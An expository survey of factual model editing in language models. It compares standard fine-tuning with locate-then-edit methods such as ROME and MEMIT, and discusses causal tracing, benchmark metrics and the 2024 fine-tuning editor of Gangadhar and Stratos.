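# Model editing by standard fine-tuning as a rival to locate-then-edit methods

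## How fine-tuning came to be the weak baseline (2020 to 2022)

Model editing is the practice of changing particular facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behavior alone. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. For example, a model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the British prime minister. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact is too expensive, so researchers look for a small change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that replaces the old fact with the new one. The obvious way to find such a change is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Between 2020 and 2022, a series of papers tested fine-tuning as an editing method, found it inadequate, and proposed more specialized methods. By the end of 2022, the leading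 specialized methods were ROME and MEMIT, which had outperformed the fine-tuning baseline.

### One edit and how to score it

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, give a typical edit, "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo", from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. The original fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, (TextEdit, is a product of, Apple), and the edit replaces Apple with Nintendo. The prompt is the sentence without its object, "TextEdit, a product of", which the edited model should complete with "Nintendo". It should give the same answer to rewordings such as "TextEdit was created by". It should still complete "Macintosh File System, a product of" with "Apple", because the edit applies only to TextEdit.

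Each of these demands has its own measure. Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to a reworded prompt, and locality is how often its answers to prompts outside the edit stay as they should be. The edit score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low value lowers it sharply. An editor with 100, 100 and 10 scores 25, while the ordinary average is 70.

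Datasets differ in what they count as a right answer. ZsRE grew out of *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which attached natural-language questions to each kind of relation. A ZsRE edit inserts a true answer, such as 1958 for "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", and succeeds only if that answer becomes the model's most probable one. To test locality, researchers ask the model an unrelated question drawn at random and check whether it answers correctly. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, got only 24.2% of those questions right before any edit. After editing, it scored between 23.2% and 24.9% with every editor that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested on it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They concluded that the measure was not sensitive to damage.

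CounterFact, their sharper test, has 21,919 records and scores each edit by comparing the probabilities of the new object and the old one. For efficacy and generalization, an edit succeeds when the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. For locality, the old object must be more probable than the new one on neighboring prompts, about ten per record, whose true answer is the old object. These prompts are about subjects chosen to resemble the edited one, because a clumsy edit is most likely to affect those. The reworded prompts used to test generalization often open with an irrelevant sentence, which matters below. For example, a prompt about a football player's position begins "It is found in the Indomalayan realm."

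### Fine-tuning as the first editor

The models here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL has 48. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token separately. The MLP contains two matrices. The first widens the vector, and the second, the down-projection, returns it to its original size.

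Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how improbable the wanted text is under the model. It can change every weight or only those in a chosen layer. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a less resource-intensive variant that freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

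Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, set out the editing task for transformers and tried plain fine-tuning first. They trained BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on 32 changed facts. Before the edit, the model answered 50.5% of the benchmark correctly. Afterwards it got roughly 80% of the changed facts right, but its accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 15% when they trained a middle layer, and to about 1% or less when they trained the first or last layer.

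Their remedy was a constraint. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, constrained fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the changed facts subject to

‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

which means that no single weight may move further than δ. A small δ blocks the edit, a large one brings the forgetting back, and the user has to find a value in between. With a well-chosen δ and training confined to the last layer, BERT-Base got 77.8% of the changed facts right and 43.4% of the others.

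Zhu and colleagues also mixed unchanged facts into the training data, which helped little in 2020, though Gangadhar and Stratos later got much better results with the same idea. The model still forgot when trained without the constraint, and mixing in unchanged facts barely changed the average of the two accuracies when the constraint was used (60.4% against 60.6% for 32 edits). Zhu and colleagues attributed this to each batch holding as many examples of the few changed facts as of the many unchanged ones, which tilted training toward the edits.

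De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, objected to constraining the change in the weights, because even a tiny change there can alter the outputs a great deal. They trained a hypernetwork, a second network that predicts the weight change for a given edit, and constrained the change in the model's outputs instead. On ZsRE questions, fine-tuning all layers made every edit succeed but preserved only 67.6% of the other answers. Zhu and colleagues' method, also applied to all layers, made only 80.7% of the edits but preserved 95.6% of the other answers. The hypernetwork made 94.7% of the edits and preserved 98.7%. Fine-tuning only the first layer came fairly close, making 98.7% of the edits and preserving 91.4%, and it did slightly better than the basic hypernetwork on reworded questions. On a fact-checking task, however, edits made by the same single-layer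 fine-tuning carried over to only 42% of rewordings.

Criticism of fine-tuning had grown firmer by the end of 2021. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) wrote that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, with failures of both locality and generalization. Their alternative, MEND, trains small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted update. Their own results were more mixed. In steering GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, toward a chosen continuation, fine-tuning had a success rate of 0.80 against MEND's 0.88 and did about four times as much damage to predictions on other text. On ZsRE questions with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, fine-tuning had a success rate of 0.87 and MEND 0.89.

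### Causal tracing

ROME started from a different question, which was where in a network a fact is stored. Meng, Bau and their co-authors used editing to check their answer.

Their method for finding the place, causal tracing, runs the same prompt through the model three times. One example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the experimenter records the hidden state for each token at each layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean state at one token and one layer, and the computation continues from there. The indirect effect of that state is the amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Repeating the third run for every token and layer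 maps the states that carry the fact.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states just before the prediction brought much of it back, as expected. Meng and colleagues also discovered an earlier site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To find the component responsible, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

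They inferred from this that the middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it. Some individual cases differed from the average (for "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token was "Mitsubishi"). Hase, Bansal and colleagues later found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit.

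### ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the down-projection matrix W of one middle-layer MLP, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, as a store of key-value pairs. The key is an input vector that represents the subject, and the value is the output vector that encodes what the model recalls about it. On this view, pretraining has set W so that Wk ≈ v for a vast number of pairs, and an edit adds one more pair while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

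ROME gets the key directly from the model by running the subject's name through it after each of twenty short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token.

With all weights fixed, gradient descent searches for the value, a vector v that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object when it replaces the MLP's normal output at the subject's last token. The loss adds the negative log probability of the new object, averaged over prompts with random texts in front, to a KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model's altered and original predictions for the prompt "[subject] is a". This second term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, so that the model still treats TextEdit as a text editor after an edit changes its maker.

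Once k and v are in hand, the new matrix follows from a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the edit holds. For any other key k′, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′. The matrix C is the uncentered covariance of the existing keys, which describes how they are spread, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that many keys share. The method gets its name from the added term, which is one column times one row and so has rank one.

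The formula requires two things that ordinary fine-tuning does not. The first is an estimate of C. Nobody can list the keys that pretraining left in W, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia text. The second is that the user must mark which words of the prompt are the subject, because ROME computes both the key and the value at the subject's last token.

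### The single-edit comparison

Meng and colleagues tested the editors on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. Their constrained fine-tuning followed Zhu and colleagues. These were the results in 2022:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
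| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning learned the new fact and carried it over to most rewordings, but it also gave the new object for many neighboring subjects. Adding the constraint protected the neighboring subjects, but the new fact then carried over to fewer rewordings. Only ROME did well on both. The methods differed more on GPT-J, where unconstrained fine-tuning scored 25.5, constrained fine-tuning 68.7 and ROME 91.5. Fifteen volunteers also compared text generated after ROME and constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

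The gap between fine-tuning and ROME was much smaller on ZsRE than on CounterFact. Gangadhar and Stratos list harmonic means on ZsRE of 45.9 for unconstrained fine-tuning and 47.9 for ROME. The case against fine-tuning as a single-fact editor therefore rested largely on CounterFact.

The fine-tuning baseline that scored 65.1 was less crude than naive fine-tuning, which in the strict sense computes the loss over every token of the edited sentence. The baseline computed it only on the new object given the prompt, the same masked loss that Gangadhar and Stratos adopted in 2024 as one of their two changes. It trained a single down-projection matrix, in a layer that Meng and colleagues chose through a search on 50 CounterFact records. They argued, reasonably, that confining the training to MLP weights already gave fine-tuning an advantage over blind optimization.

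Still, ROME's optimization had two advantages over the baseline. First, it optimized each edit with random prefixes before the prompt, where CounterFact's reworded prompts often contain irrelevant text, while the baseline's loss covered only the bare prompt. The prefixes cannot account for most of ROME's lead, since ROME scored 86.1 without them, but the experiments do not show how much they would have helped fine-tuning. Second, ROME used a KL term to protect the subject's other properties. This probably did not improve its edit score, because CounterFact's locality prompts are about different subjects.

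The covariance matrix C looks more important. ROME used it as a summary, drawn from a large body of text, of what else the layer had to handle. Constrained fine-tuning had only a uniform cap of 0.0005 on the movement of each weight, whatever that weight was doing for other facts, and unconstrained fine-tuning had only early stopping. The 22-point gap is thus between a method with a good deal of built-in protection and gradient descent with very little. This comparison could not show how much of the gap came from editing at the traced location.

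### From one edit to ten thousand

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere when they pile up. On GPT-J it performed well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to insert thousands at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of a single objective, which preserves old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME demands that the new pair hold exactly. MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares fit, and the relaxation allows an exact formula for a whole batch:

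Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the down-projection matrix, and K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side. R is the old matrix's error on those keys, calculated as the wanted values minus the values it returns. C₀ is again a covariance estimate from Wikipedia text, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ protects more of the old behavior but weakens the edits; for GPT-J, λ was 15,000.

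MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. For every fact, it first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new object. It then updates layer 3 to close about a sixth of the distance to that state, runs the model again, updates layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

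In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues again used fine-tuning as a baseline, this time with weight decay, a soft penalty, in place of the hard cap. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an edit score of 85.8, fine-tuning 67.6, ROME 50.3 and MEND 23.1. Fine-tuning had overtaken both older specialized editors, ROME and MEND. It also beat them on ZsRE, which Meng and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning applying the objective only once, to all the edits together. Fine-tuning was also faster than MEMIT, taking 29 minutes rather than 7.4 hours.

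Despite those scores, fine-tuning was not a usable editor. Its locality was 46.9, against 73.7 for MEMIT, and the model's text had become highly repetitive. A measure of variety in word sequences fell from 622 in the original model to 294, while with MEMIT it stayed at 620. But the baseline had once more received only a modest share of the effort. Fine-tuning changed only layer 21, which had worked best for single edits, while MEMIT changed six layers. The MEMIT team decided against fine-tuning more layers, reasoning that near-perfect efficacy already showed enough capacity for the edits. That reasoning is sound for efficacy, but it does not address fine-tuning's poor locality.

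## Does knowing where a fact is stored show where to edit it? (2023)

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers where causal tracing finds its largest average effects. This assumes that the way to change a fact is to edit the weights that store it. The MEMIT paper offers some support for this assumption. Edits to late MLPs, where tracing effects are low, worked considerably worse, which Meng and colleagues took as confirming the importance of the causal analysis. But that comparison uses averages over many facts, and individual facts have quite different traces. If the assumption holds, a fact with a strong trace at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact and found almost no relationship between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit.

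### 652 facts and nine layers

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. From a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already answered correctly, meaning that the true object appeared in the first 36 tokens it generated after the prompt. Many of these facts had their strongest trace outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example at layers 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer they computed two numbers. The tracing effect is the share of the probability lost to noise that returns when the experimenter restores the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. The rewrite score measures the success of an edit at that layer:

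rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new object given the prompt, so a score of 1 means that the edit raised p to its maximum. They ran ROME separately at layers 1, 5, 6 (its default in GPT-J), 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of editing it there was −0.13. A correlation of 1 would mean that edit success rises in a straight line with trace strength, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship. Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were therefore, if anything, very slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

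A regression then compared how well the tracing effect and the choice of layer edited by ROME predict the rewrite score. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Once the edited layer is known, knowing where the fact was traced therefore explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation.

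The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except 28, the last. Because the other eight averages are so close, nearly all the variation that the layer explains must come from layer 28. ROME unsurprisingly fails there, because it writes the new value at the subject's last token and no attention layers remain to carry it to the end of the prompt. The regression mostly separates one layer where ROME cannot work from eight where it nearly always does, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

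Still, tracing did only slightly better on measures with more room to vary. The edited layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success on reworded prompts, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For locality, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%. Hase and colleagues got the same negative result with GPT-2 XL, with ZsRE, and with a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where the choice of layer would most plausibly matter.

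### Making the edit more like the trace

One possible explanation was that Hase and colleagues had tested the wrong kind of edit. Causal tracing measures how a true answer recovers when noise is added to the subject, whereas an ordinary edit inserts a false answer for a subject without noise. They therefore devised four variants of the editing problem. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the true answer "Spain".

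They tried each variant with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five. The last four columns show how many percentage points of explained variation tracing added to the choice of layer:

| Editing problem | Aim in the example | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the ordinary edit) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
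| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer given under noise | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable despite a noisy subject | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tracing added almost nothing for erasure, the variant where one would most expect location to matter. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success. Hase and colleagues concluded that someone editing a model would do better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

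### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Their tentative explanation was that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject builds up gradually from layer to layer, and a strong enough change at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They also noted a difficulty for this hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

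On this account, causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt. Editing requires knowing where an intervention will best change the answer, which may be a different place.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed how a rank-one edit could change a model's answer even at a layer that never stored the original one. An MLP's down-projection maps its input to a vector with fewer dimensions, so the input can vary in many directions without affecting the output. In a GPT-2 model with 768-dimensional hidden states, these directions make up at least three quarters of the input's dimensions. Activations along some of them still differ between subjects. A rank-one edit can use those differences to write a new answer into the hidden state when the chosen subject appears.

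They demonstrated this in GPT-2 XL with pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Changing an MLP's internal activation along one well-chosen direction made the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect vanished when they removed the part of that direction that the down-projection maps to zero. Replacing the whole activation with the one from the Colosseum prompt also did almost nothing, which suggests that the layer was not supplying the answer. ROME's edits were roughly equivalent to interventions along one direction across a wide range of middle layers, so the same explanation plausibly applies to them.

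### What the result changes for ROME and for fine-tuning

Hase and colleagues credited causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. They limited their conclusions to short English prompts, two models of at most six billion parameters, and the localization and editing methods they had tried.

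The result removes one reason for choosing ROME's layers, which was that the facts are stored there. It is not evidence against ROME, which succeeded at almost every layer. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning is as good, because Hase and colleagues tuned all the editors to have high rewrite scores of no more than 99% and were not trying to rank them. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested MEMIT on models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They chose the layers by trying them out, without relying on tracing. On one of these models, LLaDA, MEMIT still carried edits over to reworded prompts substantially better than constrained fine-tuning did.

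Park and Jo also compared tracing results, averaged over facts, with edit success across layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in a second model, Dream, where edits worked well over a much broader range of layers. The LLaDA result is compatible with the 2023 finding, because traces averaged over many facts can show which region of a model is good to edit even if the trace of a single fact doesn't show where to edit that fact.

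Individual facts may not need their own layers. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL at every layer with a variant of ROME. On CounterFact, editing each fact at its best layer gave 100% rewrite accuracy, and editing all facts at one fixed layer gave 98.7%. The best fixed layers on their five datasets were between 15 and 19, close to ROME's own choice of 18. In further tests on GPT-2 XL, layers chosen by a gradient-based method beat traced layers by only 1.94% on average in overall score, and traced layers beat random ones. Averaged tracing is therefore a usable guide to the right region, though Datta and colleagues found it much slower than their gradient method.

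Some researchers now test the layers. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) swept the layers and found layer 1 best for Llama-3 and Llama-2, although earlier work had recommended layer 5 for Llama-2. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) used layers 2 to 4 for MEMIT in GPT-J instead of the original 3 to 8. Some methods still use tracing, such as *Moir* (2026), which selects the run of layers with the largest total effect. A few examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggest caution about tracing single facts. The trace for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

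### A finer kind of localization

The most direct reply to Hase and colleagues came from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that fine-tuning the components it selects often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they objected to abandoning localization altogether. Causal tracing looks for components that affect the output, which may include some that only extract a fact and format it as an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the representation of the subject.

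For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the model's internal states. They selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so they identified the components that write the answer and then selected the MLPs that feed them. They fine-tuned the selected MLPs on the new facts, together with other facts and general text to limit damage. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

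The differences showed up in tests harder than the original prompt. When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes and then asked multiple-choice questions about them, fine-tuning the lookup layers beat the other choices by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answers. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly overwritten knowledge, compared with about 20% for those edited in the lookup layers. Probes also showed that the early layers still represented the old sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

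This is good evidence that some kinds of localization help, and random selections of MLPs served as a control. However, when the edit moved every player of one sport to golf, most choices of components performed about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice and reworded questions, but the retraining test did not distinguish between the methods because none of the edited models recovered much.

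The two papers also measure different things. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, which edits to many layers can achieve. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer remained in the model. Every edit they compared was a form of fine-tuning, so if localization helps in the way they describe, fine-tuning can benefit from it too.

### Does a successful edit prove the location?

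One can also reason in the other direction, taking a successful edit as evidence that the edited place holds the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had linked 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (separate units within attention layers) to truthful answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than adding one to the outputs of 16 random heads.

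They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edit they could find, training a small LoRA update that could act only through the chosen heads. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did editing random sets of 16. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were enough on their own. The selected heads' original advantage had come largely from a weak editing method. The result does not transfer directly to ROME, which edits stored facts in MLPs rather than truthfulness through attention heads. But it shows that a successful edit in one place is weak evidence that the information is stored there, unless the experimenter has tried equally good edits elsewhere.

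Location can nevertheless matter a good deal for fine-tuning. In July 2026, Ramnauth and Scassellati, in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B new facts with LoRA in the early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. The model answered direct and reworded questions correctly 32.4% of the time after early-layer training, 52.1% after late-layer training and 89.6% after training all layers. Late-layer training also worked better than early-layer training for applying the facts to new kinds of questions, in this model and in four others. It was 23.8 percentage points better than training all layers at withholding the facts where they did not apply. The pattern largely persisted when the number of trainable parameters was equal. Ramnauth and Scassellati used synthetic facts, and they did not run causal tracing, so their results do not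 show that tracing could find the best layers to train.

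## Gangadhar and Stratos's fine-tuning editor (2024)

Hase and colleagues questioned one reason for editing at traced layers, but not whether an editor needs a special weight update at all. Gangadhar and Stratos, of Rutgers University, raised that question independently in 2024, without citing the 2023 paper. They kept ordinary fine-tuning and changed only its loss and training data. Their method roughly matched MEMIT on 10,000 CounterFact edits, though the edited model wrote much worse text. They tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which were already old in 2024, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison with ROME and MEMIT, whose developers had used the same two models.

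### The loss and the training data

Naive fine-tuning minimizes

L_naive(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x), summed over the sentences x in E

where E is the set of requested edits and p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the whole sentence. Each sentence is a prompt π followed by the new object o, so log p_θ(x) equals log p_θ(π) + log p_θ(o | π). One CounterFact edit is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" (Darrieux was a French actress). Seven of its eight words belong to the prompt. The naive loss trains the model to produce those words too, which does nothing for the edit.

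Gangadhar and Stratos dropped the first term, a change known as prompt masking, and added two further sets of sentences, P and R:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(o | π), summed over the pairs (π, o) in E ∪ P ∪ R

The model still reads the whole sentence about Darrieux, but only "English" counts toward the loss.

P holds pseudo-paraphrases, which are the edited sentences with random words from the unedited model added in front. The wording of the fact does not change. One example is "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", where again only "English" counts toward the loss. These sentences teach the model to give the new answer whatever comes before the prompt, which suits CounterFact's reworded prompts with their irrelevant openings.

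R contains facts that the edit should leave alone, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago". Without them, the loss would not penalize the model for answering "English" for every actor, or for every prompt. Gangadhar and Stratos drew these facts at random from the benchmark's training split and removed any that also appeared in the evaluation. Their other example, "Haines Borough is within Nevada", is false (the borough is in Alaska), so some of the facts in R may have taught the model errors.

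For each edit, Gangadhar and Stratos generated 15 pseudo-paraphrases and took 20 other facts. With the edit itself, that makes 36 sentences per edit, or 360,000 for all 10,000 edits. They trained GPT-J on these with LoRA, which took 2 to 2.5 hours on 8 GPUs.

Earlier editors had already used the masked loss, random prefixes and unchanged facts. Zhu and colleagues had blamed the equal split between edited and unchanged facts in each batch for their poor results. The 2024 batches had a similar balance, 16 sentences to 20, so the balance alone cannot explain why training on unchanged facts now worked.

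### Ten thousand edits at once

These were the results on GPT-J, with each row of fine-tuning adding one change to the row above it:

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | CounterFact edit score | ZsRE locality | ZsRE edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 44.8 |
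| + prompt masking | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 32.9 | 58.3 |
| + pseudo-paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| + random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 35.6 | 62.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 26.6 | 50.8 |

The edit score of the full method on CounterFact is

3 / (1/98.8 + 1/93.6 + 1/72.0) = 3 / 0.0347 ≈ 86.5

The ordinary average of the three numbers would be 88.1. Fine-tuning scored 0.7 points higher than MEMIT because its edits carried over to more reworded prompts, although MEMIT did slightly better on locality. The two methods can fairly be considered tied.

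On CounterFact, prompt masking improved efficacy but slightly reduced locality, although Gangadhar and Stratos had expected it to limit the damage to other facts. Adding the pseudo-paraphrases then raised generalization by 30 points. The score of 63.7 was still below the 67.6 of the MEMIT paper's fine-tuning baseline.

The random facts raised locality from 38.0 to 72.0. In *Better Call SAUL*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2024) later tested the two kinds of added data separately, training all of GPT-J's layers without LoRA. The masked loss alone scored 62.4. Adding random facts raised the score to 85.3, adding pseudo-paraphrases raised it to 70.7, and adding both raised it to 86.6. The random facts therefore account for most of the editor's success on CounterFact. A later paper, *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, instead attributes the earlier failures of fine-tuning to the order of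 training and the batch size.

On ZsRE, the masked loss was enough to beat MEMIT without any added data, but the scores overstate fine-tuning's advantage. The unedited GPT-J answered 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly, while the full fine-tuning method answered 35.6%. An editor that left other knowledge unchanged would stay at 27.0%, so the extra points probably come from practice at answering questions in the ZsRE format. With 27.0% in place of 35.6%, the full method's edit score would fall from 62.0 to 52.3, only a little above MEMIT's 50.8.

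Gangadhar and Stratos also edited GPT-J with 1,266 facts from a simplified version of WikiRecent, a dataset of facts that had changed in Wikidata after July 2022. The full method scored 68.5, MEMIT 67.3, naive fine-tuning 55.8 and ROME 35.0. Every editor's locality score was within two points of the original model's 45.3. The full method's small lead over MEMIT came mostly from generalization, where it scored 84.6 against MEMIT's 80.2.

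Adding a direct preference optimization (DPO) term to the loss lowered the CounterFact score from 86.5 to 85.5. Efficacy stayed at 98.8, where there was little left to gain, and locality dropped by about two points. DPO trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, which seemed to suit CounterFact because the benchmark scores the new object against the old one. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO for editing, in which the rejected answer is whatever the model currently generates.

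### One edit at a time

Single editing is harder for this method because one edit gives the model very little to learn from. In their single-edit tests on GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with the 15 training facts most similar to the edit, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Each edit took about 1.4 seconds.

On CounterFact, the method scored 83.1, well above the fine-tuning baselines from 2022 (65.1 and 66.9) but below ROME (89.2). ROME did better on all three measures, including generalization (96.4 against 87.3) and locality (75.4 against 69.0). On ZsRE, the method scored higher than ROME, 51.4 against 47.9. It gave the new answer to 99.9% of reworded questions, against ROME's 88.1%, but more of its lead came from a small advantage in locality (26.1 against 24.2), because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which the lowest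 of the three values affects most.

Training on the most similar facts available probably inflates the CounterFact result somewhat. CounterFact's locality test also uses subjects that resemble the edited one, so this is close to training for the test.

### Simplicity and its price

Part of the argument against specialized editors is convenience. MEMIT requires the user to choose layers, mark the subject in each prompt and estimate a covariance matrix from Wikipedia text. Gangadhar and Stratos needed none of this. Their method treats the model as a black box, so it should carry over to a new architecture without new derivations, and it benefits from any general improvement in training, such as LoRA. They suggested that editing could become part of standard training.

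Despite these advantages, the method moves much of the work from the algorithm to the data. It requires a full training run and 35 additional sentences for every edit. The MEMIT paper reported 7.4 hours for the same number of edits, but the two teams used different machines, so the times do not show which method requires less compute.

The random facts raise a more serious concern because they come from the same benchmark as the locality tests, with the same relations and much the same phrasing. Removing the evaluation facts prevents the model from memorizing the answers, but it still trains on the same kind of sentences as the test contains. Even in the WikiRecent experiment, both the protective facts and the locality prompts came from CounterFact. Someone correcting a deployed model has no training split that matches the questions users will ask. MEMIT's covariance matrix, by contrast,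 comes from general text, although its developers tuned other settings on CounterFact. None of the experiments replaced the benchmark facts with ordinary text alone, so it is unclear how much of the locality gain depends on this match.

### Would the same data help other editors?

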